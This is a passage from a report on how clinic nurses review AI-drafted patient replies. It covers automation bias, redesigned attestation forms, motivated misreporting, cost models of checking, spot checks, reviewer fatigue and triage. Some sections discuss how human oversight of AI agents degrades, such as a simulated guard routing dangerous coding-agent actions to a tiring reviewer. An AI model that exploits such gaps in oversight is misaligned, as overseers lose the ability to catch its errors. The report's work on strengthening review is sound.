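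Answering first did not help. In the last block, those who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's verdict first. The gap may be partly chance, because with 24 people in each group and a lot of variation between them, its standard error is about seven percentage points. This is not enough evidence to conclude that answering first does harm, but the trial showed no sign of the protection that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

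The initial verdicts of the people who answered first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so their listening had not become worse. But from the second block onwards, their final verdicts were less accurate than their initial ones. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct initial verdict and agreed with every wrong one, so anyone who switched to the AI's verdict gave up a correct answer.

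Giving way was not foolish, given what the participants had been led to believe. Take a doctor who classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly alone, a figure chosen for illustration, and who believes the AI is right 96% of the time. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds that it is the AI are

(0.96 × 0.25) : (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 : 1

When the AI is right 96% of the time, a doctor who disagrees with it should switch to its answer. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, the odds become three to one that the doctor's answer is the right one, but a doctor who still believes the AI is 96% accurate has no reason to stop switching. Answering first lets the doctor form an independent opinion, but it doesn't show how accurate the AI is that day.

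The participants' confidence ratings fit this explanation. Those who answered first grew less confident in their initial verdicts, even though the verdicts were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI. The policy analysts who abandoned their chosen method when an AI agent favoured another may have done something similar.

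In the trial's last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, which may have confused people. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order. Few real systems fail as completely or as fast as the one in the trial. It is unclear how far the results apply to a wrong dose. A doctor who disagreed with the AI about a heart sound could only listen to the recording again, whereas a nurse who disagrees with a draft about a dose can look at the medication list, which will usually show whether the draft is right. Answering first should therefore work better for facts that somebody can look up than for matters of judgement.

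### How close these studies come to testing a form

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some reviewers of AI outputs a fixed attestation form and others a plain approve button. Ghosh and colleagues came closest, since their control group only had to click "Proceed". But none of their questions had a right answer, nobody vouched for the result, and the control group also rated the work twice and wrote feedback on it. A nurse who clicks "approve" does far less, so the experiment may understate what a form adds to a plain approve button.

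The meal and heart-sound experiments varied when people saw the AI's answer, but did not test an attestation form. The *PLOS ONE* trial randomised a required form, but the people who filled it in were authors describing their own work. Huang and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a closer test in which some accountants see the AI's advice and others must also complete the verification questions. Anyone who adopts a form now is relying on evidence from related problems, including clinical ones.

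### The clinic's five statements, rewritten

With that caution, the clinic can still improve its present form. The new version first shows the patient's message and record, with the draft hidden. Replies about parking skip the questions about the record. The software should decide which replies those are, because a nurse in a hurry would have a reason to classify every reply as being about parking.

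1. "I have read the draft" becomes **"Mark each part of the patient's message that needs an answer."** The old statement is as true of faulty drafts as of sound ones. Nurses answer the new one before the draft appears, with a click or two, and their marks stay on the screen when it does. This should help them notice omissions.

2. "It is accurate" becomes **"Mark the riskiest thing the draft assumes about this patient."** No nurse can vouch for every sentence of 100 drafts a day, but a nurse can pick out the sentence that assumes the patient still takes 20 mg and check it before sending. This question has to come after the draft appears. It borrows from the more promising of the two questions that Ghosh and colleagues tested, whose benefit is still uncertain. Their participants could choose from assumptions that an AI had written, but the clinic should leave these out, since nurses might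 simply adopt the AI's view of where the risk lies.

3. "It fits the patient's record" becomes **"What dose is the patient taking now, and when did it last change?"** The nurse answers before seeing the draft and can't copy from it. The alternative answer is "The record does not show this", which sends the message to a doctor. For a reply about a test, the question would ask for the latest result and its date.

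4. "It is safe to send" becomes **"What should happen to this draft?"**, with the choices "send it as it is", "send it with my correction" and "pass it to a doctor". The old statement asked for a single yes to cover the dose, the omissions and the advice. The new one asks for a decision that the nurse has to make anyway, and a nurse with a doubt can act on it without having to declare the draft unsafe. The software should not preselect any of the choices.

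5. "I take responsibility" becomes **a line of text beside the send button: "By sending this reply, you take responsibility for it."** It needs no tick, because the nurse accepts responsibility by sending the reply. Taking it out of the list also stops it from passing for a fifth of the checking.

The heart-sound trial also suggests that when the nurse's dose differs from the draft's, the software should show both beside the medication list and ask the nurse to mark the entry that shows which dose is correct. The software should keep the nurse's first answer so that the clinic can later check how often nurses abandon a correct answer.

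An AI-drafted reply might keep a patient on 20 mg of a drug when the doctor halved the dose to 10 mg last week. On the new form, the nurse opens the medication list and enters 10 mg and last Tuesday's date before seeing the draft. The nurse could still approve the draft, but the 10 mg entry would be on the screen. If nobody had updated the record, the nurse's answer would match the draft and the wrong reply would still go out.

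## What each answer costs the reviewer

On the clinic's new form, a nurse can send the draft unchanged, send it with a correction or pass it to a doctor. Sending it unchanged takes one click. Correcting it or telling a doctor what is wrong takes longer, so a nurse who half suspects an error at the end of a shift has a reason to decide that the draft is probably fine.

Survey researchers call it *motivated misreporting* when people choose the answer that avoids follow-up work. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* classes it as a kind of satisficing. It differs from the shortcuts described earlier because the person may know the true answer and still not give it.

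### Learning to say no

Surveys use filter questions to find out which further questions apply to someone. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) gives the example of a survey about work. People who say they have held a full-time job must then give the dates, weekly hours and industry. The same happens with part-time work, and by then most people can see that only a yes brings more questions. Researchers call this format *interleafed*. In the *grouped* format, people answer all the filter questions before they get any follow-ups, so they can't learn this until it is too late to avoid the extra questions.

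When researchers assign people to the two formats at random, those in the grouped format usually say yes more often. Duan, Alegria and colleagues (2007) found this with questions about mental health services. The odds that people reported using a service were 1.4 to 3.1 times as high when the questions came together near the start of the interview. But people might have been avoiding a painful subject rather than extra work, so Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, mostly asked about less sensitive topics. The difference generally appeared there too. It grew as people went through more filters, and it was larger when the follow-up questions were harder.

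More yeses aren't necessarily more accurate, since people who answer one filter question after another may start agreeing out of habit. Kreuter and colleagues checked the answers to some of their questions against records and were surprised to find that the grouped answers were no more accurate.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) got a clearer result in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*. They telephoned people in Germany and asked 18 filter questions about clothes they had bought, jobs they had held and sources of income, with four follow-ups for each yes. They then linked the answers to administrative records. Answers were more accurate when the filter questions were grouped. The records strongly supported the idea that people said no to avoid work, and gave less support to acquiescence, though the misreporting did not always occur. The two record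 checks disagree, but the German study was designed to separate the two explanations, so it probably deserves more weight.

The effect is moderate. Bach and colleagues compared four sets of survey data from three countries and found that people in the interleafed format said yes to 3 to 8 percentage points fewer of the filters. (The labels in the paper's table of these results appear to be reversed, but its text and regressions agree on the direction.) The smallest difference, in an American face-to-face survey, could be due to chance. Bach and colleagues had expected people who were hard to recruit to misreport the most, but found little sign of this. The clinic therefore shouldn't assume that only the nurses who complain about the form will avoid its follow-up work.

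Not everyone gets worse with practice. Eckman estimates that households in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey underreport their purchases by about five percentage points in the first round of interviews. But among more than 10,000 people who completed all four rounds, the quality of the answers tended to improve.

Interviewers have the same incentive, and their position is closer to a nurse's because they are at work. In *Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions?*, Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman (2015) found that as interviewers gained experience, those paid per interview and little monitored collected fewer yes answers, while those paid by the hour and monitored collected more. The two groups also worked in different survey modes, so the difference may not come from pay or monitoring.

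### When "problem found" opens a report

Many review forms work like an interleafed survey. Selecting "no problem" ends the task, while selecting "problem found" opens a page that asks for the type of error, its severity, an explanation and the correct text. If the clinic used such a page and it took three minutes to complete, the nurse would learn after one or two reports how much extra work an objection involves.

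A difference of 3 to 8 points would be small compared with the two-thirds of faulty drafts that doctors missed in the Biro simulation. But a survey follow-up usually takes only seconds to answer, and Kreuter and colleagues found a larger effect with harder follow-ups, so a report that takes three minutes might have a larger effect too.

The clinic could copy the grouped format by having nurses judge ten drafts and then write reports on the ones they flagged. This would probably help only on the first day. Grouping works in a survey because people don't yet know about the follow-up questions, but after that day the nurses would know about the reports.

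Delaying the reports would also make them worse. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018) describes 59 US Census Bureau test interviews about household spending. In the grouped format, some people couldn't remember having said yes to an item, and others gave details of the wrong purchase. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, ten strongly preferred to give the details straight away. Kreuter and colleagues also found more missing answers to follow-up questions in the grouped format. So a nurse who finds an error should mark the sentence at once, which takes one click, even if the explanation comes later.

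### Checking an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether extra work discourages people from objecting to AI suggestions. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Beside each table was a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

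Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Half the participants had to correct each figure they marked as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, for being among the most accurate 10%. Everyone was scored on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

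People who had to enter corrections marked fewer figures as wrong. They accepted more incorrect figures, as the theory of motivated misreporting predicts, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but about the same once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. Beck and colleagues mention the accepted errors in their abstract but not the drop in rejected correct figures, which makes the requirement seem more harmful than the full results do.

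In this report's terms, requiring corrections lowered both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Since accuracy did not fall, the false-alarm rate must have dropped by more than the catch rate. One plausible reason is that people who looked for the right figure sometimes found that the AI had already given it. The clinic might still not want this trade, because a false alarm takes a colleague a few minutes, while a missed error could harm a patient.

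Objecting also took little effort in this experiment. The right figure was often in the table on the same screen, and the task ended after ten tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that the effort of entering corrections might matter more in a longer task.

The bonus had no consistent effect. This is weak evidence against rewarding careful work, since the bonus was a one-in-ten chance of £0.75, worth 7.5 pence on average. Some errors were also too hard for extra effort to help much, because catching them required understanding the rules. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions.

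People judged the remaining figures in about the same way whether the first three were right or wrong. So a run of bad drafts on Monday morning may not make the clinic's nurses more careful for the rest of the day.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of them had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They also rejected more of the right figures. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, a person who is quick to object will score well. At the clinic, where three drafts in 100 are faulty, most of that person's objections would be false alarms. The study also didn't assign attitudes at random, so it doesn't show that making nurses more sceptical would make them better reviewers.

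### When looking pays

In a simple model, a nurse cares only about time. Opening the record and checking the draft takes *c* seconds, and reporting an error takes *r* seconds. A draft is faulty with probability *p*, and a nurse who checks it finds the error with probability *d*. If a faulty reply goes out, the nurse faces a complaint or an investigation with probability *q*, and then loses *L* seconds.

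A nurse who approves without looking pays nothing now but may pay later. A nurse who looks pays for the check, for reporting any error it reveals, and sometimes for an error that it doesn't reveal. The average costs per draft are:

not looking = p·q·L

looking = c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·q·L

Looking is the cheaper choice only if

c < p·d·(q·L − r)

which is the same as q·L > r + c/(p·d). The quantity q·L is the average cost to the nurse of a missed error, counting all the misses that nobody ever traces.

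Suppose, for illustration, that checking a draft takes 30 seconds, reporting an error takes 180 seconds, 3% of drafts are faulty, and a nurse who checks finds 80% of the errors. Checking then saves the nurse time only if a missed error would later take up more than 1,430 seconds of the nurse's time on average, or about 24 minutes. If only one missed error in 100 has consequences for the nurse, that one would have to take up about 40 hours.

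A nurse who has already noticed an error faces a much easier decision. The check is done, so reporting is worthwhile whenever q·L is more than *r*, which is 180 seconds. If the nurse loses ten minutes on average for each miss, the nurse will report errors noticed by chance but won't open records to look for others. If the average loss is two minutes, the nurse won't report even the errors already noticed.

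| Situation | Looking pays if an average miss costs more than | Reporting a noticed error pays if an average miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic as described | 1,430 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 8% of drafts are faulty | 650 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 0.1% of drafts are faulty | 37,700 seconds | 180 seconds |
| A report takes 10 seconds | 1,260 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A check takes 10 seconds | 600 seconds | 180 seconds |

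Shortening the report makes a large difference to a nurse who has seen an error but hardly affects whether a nurse checks the record. Making the record quicker to check encourages checking much more, so the clinic should start there if its nurses rarely open the record.

The second row could describe the clinic's own medication replies. If all three faulty drafts were among 37 replies about medication, about 8% of those would be faulty, and it would make sense for a nurse to check them and approve the parking replies without checking. The third row describes the better AI, which gets one draft in 1,000 wrong. Checking its drafts would be worthwhile only if an average missed error took up more than ten hours of the nurse's time.

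### Conscience and other omissions

The model's most serious omission is conscience. Nurses don't want to harm patients, whether or not anyone would find out. In the model, sparing one patient a serious error takes only 24 minutes, so a nurse willing to give up half an hour for that should check the drafts even if *q* is zero. Most nurses would surely be willing. On these numbers, then, a conscientious nurse should check every draft, and self-interest alone can't explain why the qualified doctors in the Biro simulation missed so many errors.

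Part of the explanation may be that reviewers act on the error rate they perceive. Nobody tells the nurse that 3% of drafts are faulty. A nurse who hasn't noticed an error in weeks may believe the rate is closer to one in 1,000, and then looking seems worthwhile only if a miss matters as much as ten hours of work. Conscience can also be a reason not to look, since spending 30 seconds on each of 100 drafts takes 50 minutes a day, during which other patients wait.

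A nurse with automation bias may also never consider whether to check the record, because the dose in the draft already seems to answer the question. The model assumes that every nurse makes that choice. It leaves out false alarms, which take time and may embarrass the nurse, and it treats a check as something a nurse either does or skips, although many people will glance at the record for five seconds. So its thresholds are useful for comparing forms but can't predict how many nurses will check.

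### Making objections cheaper

The clinic could make both answers take the same amount of work, so that nobody saves time by approving, but it should do so without adding work to approvals. A three-minute form for each of the 97 sound drafts would take nearly five hours a day. The antibiotic trial added typing to the prescriptions that the researchers wanted to discourage, but here the extra work would fall mostly on good replies.

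The rewritten form already equalises part of the work, because nurses have to look up and enter the current dose before they see the draft, whatever they then decide. They still have to compare the two doses, and if that takes three seconds, the threshold for looking falls from 1,430 seconds to about 305. A nurse could still invent a dose to save time, but it would often contradict the record, and software could catch that.

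Beck and colleagues recommend having different people judge and correct the outputs if the drop in objections is a concern. At the clinic, the nurse would mark the wrong sentence and a colleague would do the rest, which might cut the nurse's time per report, *r*, from 180 seconds to ten. The good reviewer from the first section, who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound drafts, would hand over about seven drafts a day. At three minutes each, these would take the colleague about 22 minutes.

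If passing a draft on becomes easier than reviewing it, nurses may start to pass on whatever is long or awkward. This is also motivated misreporting, with "problem" as the convenient answer. In the experiment with emissions figures, people who had to supply the right figure raised fewer false alarms, which suggests a way to limit this. The clinic could ask the nurse to mark both the wrong sentence and the entry in the record that contradicts it. That takes a few seconds if the record is on the screen, and it gives the colleague somewhere to start. For an omission, the nurse could mark the part of the patient's message that the draft failed to answer.

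### Spot checks

Even if reporting an error took no time, the nurse in the model would look only if they would lose more than 1,250 seconds to an average miss. The clinic can increase that loss by making misses more likely to come back to the nurse. It can do this without waiting for a patient to complain by using spot checks, in which a trusted colleague reviews a random sample of drafts before they go out and compares the result with the nurse's verdict.

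Suppose a miss found by a check leads to retraining that takes the nurse four hours, and that no other misses come back to the nurse. With the original times, the chance of a check would have to be at least 1,430 ÷ 14,400, or about 10%, so the clinic would have to check about ten drafts per nurse each day. Even then, a nurse who approved everything would usually go three or four working days before a check exposed an error, so the clinic should tell nurses about the checks in advance.

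Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out the general case, using students who grade each other's essays as their example. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or judge it by its length and grammar, which takes almost none. Teaching assistants regrade some of the essays, and the students' rewards depend on how well their grades match. On essays that nobody regrades, every student gets the same fixed reward. The smallest chance of a check that makes careful reading worthwhile is

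chance of a check = cost of effort ÷ (reward for a careful grade − reward for the best effortless grade)

where both rewards are averages for essays that an assistant regrades.

The clinic could easily reward the wrong behavior. Suppose it pays nurses for agreeing with the colleague who does the spot checks. A nurse who approves everything will agree 97% of the time, while the good reviewer will agree only about 94.5% of the time because of the false alarms. Nurses would then earn more by approving everything without looking, and more checks would only strengthen that incentive.

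Gao and colleagues assume that when someone checks the work, careful reviewing earns more than guessing. Their scoring rule corrects for lucky agreement. At the clinic, a nurse would gain a point when their verdict on a draft matched the checker's. The nurse would lose a point when their verdict on a second draft matched the checker's verdict on an unrelated third draft. Someone who approves everything averages zero, while the good reviewer averages about 0.04 points per check. The average score is proportional to the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which the clinic wants to widen. The good reviewer's average is small because faulty drafts are rare. The clinic could learn more per check by including drafts it knows are faulty.

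Checking takes a trusted person's time, but having two nurses review each draft and rewarding them for agreeing may not reduce the amount of checking the clinic needs. Two nurses who approve everything always agree, and neither gains by being the only one to read the drafts. Economists call schemes that compare people's answers with one another *peer prediction*. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, adding such rewards to spot checks never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it. Comparing answers may still be useful where nobody can establish the truth. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a scale for how much spot checking a given scheme can replace, from none to the equivalent of checking every task.

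The proof is about people who weigh effort against reward, so it leaves out many of the same things as the model. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system based on spot checks worked well over three years of a large university class, but a grade is a more immediate incentive than any the clinic is likely to offer.

They also suggest that the chance of a check could depend on the reviewer's answer. The clinic could do this straight away, because a doctor or another colleague already looks at every draft that a nurse flags. It could spot-check only approved drafts, mostly replies about medication.

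## How many questions and reviews a person can handle

In the cost model, a nurse who checks a draft finds 80% of the errors, whether it is the first draft of the morning or the hundredth, but nurses get tired and bored. Survey researchers call the decline in answer quality as questions accumulate *respondent fatigue*. Someone may lose concentration towards the end of one long form or after a day of short ones, or may stop noticing a form after seeing it for weeks. These problems need different remedies. Cutting the clinic's form to two questions would shorten each review, but the nurse would still have 100 to do and would see the same questions every day.

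### One long form

In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) shuffled blocks of questions in interviews with about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, so some people reached a given question up to half an hour later than others. The interviews lasted about two and a half hours.

When a question asked people to list things, such as gifts of money they had made, they usually named fewer if it came later in the interview. Scaled to an hour's delay, the drop was 26% to 64% for four of the five topics, and the fifth showed none. When the interviewer asked about each item on a fixed list, the drop was 10% to 19% for four of nine topics, with no clear effect for the rest. The two formats covered different topics, which may explain the difference, but a tired person plausibly does better with a prompt for each item. That would be a reason to ask nurses specifically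 about the dose instead of asking them to list whatever is wrong.

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) found a similar decline in online questionnaires with stated lengths of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. People answered the later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly.

But a longer form doesn't always produce worse answers. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (*Surely Shorter is Better?*, 2025) sent half of 4,000 Austrian households a questionnaire with 274 questions and the other half one with 182. Of the 121 shared questions they examined, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups also varied their answers about equally on a 21-item list near the end. But more than 60% of the households never took part, so the study probably missed many of the people most likely to tire.

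The clinic's form takes a minute or two, so a nurse is unlikely to tire between its first question and its last. But the nurse answers each question 100 times a day, so an extra question that takes ten seconds adds nearly 17 minutes of work. That is enough time to open 33 patient records at 30 seconds each.

### One long day

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the best evidence from medicine does not show a similar decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* analyses the work of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they detected did not clearly change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, even though screening found cancer in fewer than one woman in 100.

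The study doesn't quite rule out a decline in detection. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to odds about 8% lower, with an interval from about 21% lower to 3% higher. The readers also presumably had some say in when to stop, so the longest runs may come from people who still felt fresh.

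As a session goes on, reviewers may also flag fewer outputs without missing more errors. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, found that seven readers at an English screening centre called women back for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Some of those extra recalls may have been false alarms, so a drop in the number of drafts a nurse flags doesn't by itself show that the nurse has stopped checking them.

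In *Take a break*, an experiment with two-hour sessions of reading breast scans, readers who had a break felt less tired and showed fewer signs of fatigue in their blinking, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. This weakens the case for enforced breaks, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee AI agents because they consider fatigue physiologically inevitable. The clinic should give its nurses breaks for their wellbeing, but shouldn't count on them catching more errors as a result.

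Nurses may still be more likely than radiologists to cut corners late in the day, because a radiologist's evidence is already on the screen.

### The same form for months

People don't necessarily take more shortcuts just because they have seen the questions before. *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which members of a German online panel completed six surveys. The researchers randomly assigned some members to get the same questions in every survey and others to get them only in the last. They measured shortcuts by comparing answers to two versions of each question, such as an agree/disagree version and an item-specific one.

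People took shortcuts from the start. In the first survey, 23% agreed that men are emotionally better suited to politics than women, but only 8% chose that view in the item-specific version. Among the 552 people who completed all six monthly surveys, shortcuts did not become steadily more or less common. In the last survey, people who had answered the same questions five times before took about as many shortcuts as people seeing the questions for the first time.

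This is mildly good news for the clinic, but members of a commercial panel had probably answered so many surveys that their habits were already settled. We can't infer much about 100 exposures a day from six in six months either. Kraemer and colleagues did not measure straightlining. One earlier study found that it increased as panel members gained experience, and another found no change.

Reviewers of AI-written code seem to become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 people reviewing the work of the coding agent Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewing the work of another agent, Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, so the paper favours *habituation*, a weakening response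 to something repeated, over learned trust in the agents as the explanation. Approval rates don't measure how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

Research on security warnings comes closer to measuring mistakes. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), 102 students installed and ranked phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and tested them on this rule beforehand. The students saw about five warnings a day, roughly a third of which listed a forbidden permission.

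Students who always saw the same warning rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. The other students saw a warning that changed its appearance each time, using 16 designs, half of them animated. Their rejection rate also started at 87% but fell only to 76%. Varying the warning still helped after three weeks, but the varied warnings also became less effective over time, and the experiment was too short to show how well they would work in the fourth month.

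The students paid somewhat more attention to a warning after a day without one. In a separate experiment, brain scans and eye tracking over a working week also showed that attention partly recovered overnight. But the students' fall from 87% to 55% happened despite the nights and two weekends in between, so time off is unlikely to fully restore reviewers' attention to the form.

Changing the look of the clinic's form would probably help less than changing the look of the warning did in this experiment. A student could reject the app based on the warning alone, but a nurse who notices that the form has turned red still has to open the record. The form also competes for attention with every other box the nurse clicks through. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue that people who learn to ignore unimportant notifications may also start ignoring security warnings.

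### How more requests can stop fewer errors

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens if every request for approval uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan did not observe real reviewers and chose the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, so the results show what would happen if people tired in this way.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing a person's approval or as too dangerous to allow. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score. Actions that score above a threshold go to the simulated reviewer, and the rest run unseen. If the reviewer has already handled ℓ requests, the chance of stopping a dangerous action is

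r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to that point. The chance is down to 60% after 45 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
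|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review does worse because safe actions fill the queue, and the reviewer is tired by the time they reach the dangerous ones. Sending too few also does badly because dangerous actions then run unreviewed. Leaving actions out of review helps only if they are safer than the ones that stay in. If the guard chose at random, the formula implies that the reviewer would always stop more dangerous actions by seeing more, since even an exhausted reviewer stops one in five of the dangerous actions they see.

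The best share of drafts for the clinic to review is probably much lower than the simulation's 64%, because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, while 3% of the clinic's drafts are faulty. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike the doctors in the Biro simulation. If nurses resembled the mammogram readers, the curve would be nearly flat and the argument would be much weaker.

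Turan's formula implies that reviewing the riskiest drafts first would catch more faulty ones while still leaving no draft unread. Suppose again that all the faulty drafts are among the 37 replies about medication, and that the nurse has a capacity of 25. If those replies are spread evenly through the day's 100, the formula gives a catch rate of about 56%. If the nurse reviews them first, it gives about 96%. A real nurse is unlikely to catch 96%, but reordering the queue takes almost no effort, and the clinic loses little if the curve turns out to be flat.

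### Reviewing 20 drafts instead of 100

Even a nurse who never tires has only so many minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as an inequality:

number of outputs × time per output ≤ reviewer time available

A nurse with an hour a day for reviewing can spend 36 seconds on each of 100 drafts, or three minutes on each of 20. The 30-second check in the earlier cost model covered only looking at the record. The nurse also has to read the patient's message and the draft, look for omissions and fill in the form.

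Assume, purely for illustration, that nurses catch 15% of the errors when they review all 100 drafts and 65% when they review 20. The number of errors they stop in a day is

errors among the day's drafts × share of those errors that the nurse sees × catch rate

| Drafts the nurse reviews | Share of errors the nurse sees | Catch rate | Errors stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 15% | 0.45 of 3 |
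| 20 that a risk screen selects | 70% | 65% | 1.37 of 3 |
| 20 at random | 20% | 65% | 0.39 of 3 |

If a screen puts 70% of the errors among the 20 drafts the nurse reviews, the nurse stops three times as many errors as by reviewing every draft. With a random 20, the nurse stops slightly fewer errors than by reviewing every draft, despite reviewing each one far more carefully. Reviewing 20 is better only if the screen captures more than 15 ÷ 65, or about 23%, of the errors. A random selection captures 20%, so on these numbers a crude screen, such as picking out replies that mention a drug, would probably pass that threshold.

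The result depends heavily on the two catch rates. If nurses caught a third of the errors when reviewing everything, as the doctors in the Biro simulation did, the screen would have to capture 51% of the errors. If nurses caught 15% when reviewing everything and only 30% when reviewing 20 drafts, it would have to capture half. The 65% is the least certain number here, since none of these studies cut a reviewer's load by four-fifths and measured the effect. Some improvement is likely, because the nurse has five times as long per draft and errors are less rare, at about one in ten of the selected drafts, which makes checking more worthwhile.

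The clinic's choice of AI system also affects how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The human review rate needed to reach a 76% reliability target was 39.2% for the first system and 29.6% for the second. The most likely reason is that the second system's mistakes were easier to identify in advance.

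After switching to the screen, the clinic might think its AI had got worse. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe. A clinic whose nurses catch 0.45 errors a day finds an error in about one draft in 220. With the screen, its nurses would catch 1.37 a day, so the recorded error rate would triple even though the drafts were no worse.

### The drafts nobody reviews

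In this example, the other 80 drafts contain 0.9 errors a day. If the clinic sends them automatically, those errors all reach patients, along with about 0.7 that the nurse misses among the 20. That makes 1.6 bad replies a day, compared with 2.55 when the nurse skims everything. Fewer patients come to harm, but a mistake in a reply that the clinic knowingly sent unread may be harder to defend than a mistake that a nurse approved.

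The unread drafts would be safer on average than the approved ones, because the screen sends the nurse the riskiest drafts. About 1.1% of the 80 unread drafts are faulty. If the nurse also wrongly flags 5% of the sound drafts among the other 20, about 4% of the drafts the nurse approves are faulty. Approval still means that a draft is less likely to be faulty than it seemed before review, but not that it is safer than an unread draft.

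The clinic should record the 80 drafts as unreviewed and take responsibility for them itself. Attaching a nurse's name to them would recreate the false record that the form was supposed to prevent. Any draft that amounts to a significant treatment decision should go to a nurse whatever its risk score, since British guidance expects a person to review each such decision before it takes effect.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests automating low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for those that are irreversible, novel or high-impact. A reply is hard to take back once a patient has acted on it, so the clinic should send drafts without review only when an error would do little harm. Staff could write the remaining replies themselves or hold them until a nurse has time, though a late answer about medication can also do harm.

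Screens also miss errors. A patient might ask where to park and add, in the last line, that the new tablets are making them dizzy. If the screen classifies the message as a parking question, the nurse never sees it. The clinic won't learn of such misses unless someone reviews a random sample of the unread drafts. Reviewing five a day would turn up a faulty one only about every 18 working days, so a poor screen could go unnoticed for months.

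### Shorter forms, rotation and daily limits

Cutting questions saves time on every draft, and the clinic should start by cutting those whose answers nobody uses. On the rewritten form, the request to mark the draft's riskiest assumption has the weakest evidence behind it. If answering it takes 15 seconds per draft, dropping it would free 25 minutes a day. The question about the current dose should stay on every medication reply.

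Rotating the questions from draft to draft would make it harder to answer from habit. But if the dose question appeared on only a third of the medication replies, the form would no longer prompt the nurse to check the record for the other two-thirds. The clinic could rotate the less important questions, though the German panel gives little reason to expect much benefit.

Rotating reviewers may be more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving them between tasks, including between versions of the same task with and without AI. A nurse who writes some replies from scratch has to open the patient's record to do so, and keeps up the skill needed for reviewing. The suggestion comes from general research on automation, not from a trial with reviewers. Writing replies also takes longer than approving them.

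A daily limit does more than any of these to protect the time each draft gets, but it also creates a queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and deciding beforehand what to do when the work exceeds it. The system could slow down, pause its less important tasks or bring in more reviewers. If the clinic has 37 medication replies to review in a day and a limit of 20, 17 will be left over. It could pass them to a second nurse or tell those patients to expect an answer tomorrow. Without a rule for the extra replies, the nurse on duty will have to decide at the end of the shift, when approving all 17 is the fastest way to clear the queue.

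## Testing whether the reviewers evaluate

If the nurse did approve those 17 replies without reading them, the completed forms would look like all the others. The software doesn't accept an incomplete form, so a completion rate of 100% shows only that the software enforces this rule. Even where people could leave boxes blank, as in the Copenhagen operating theatres, the records overstated what they had done.

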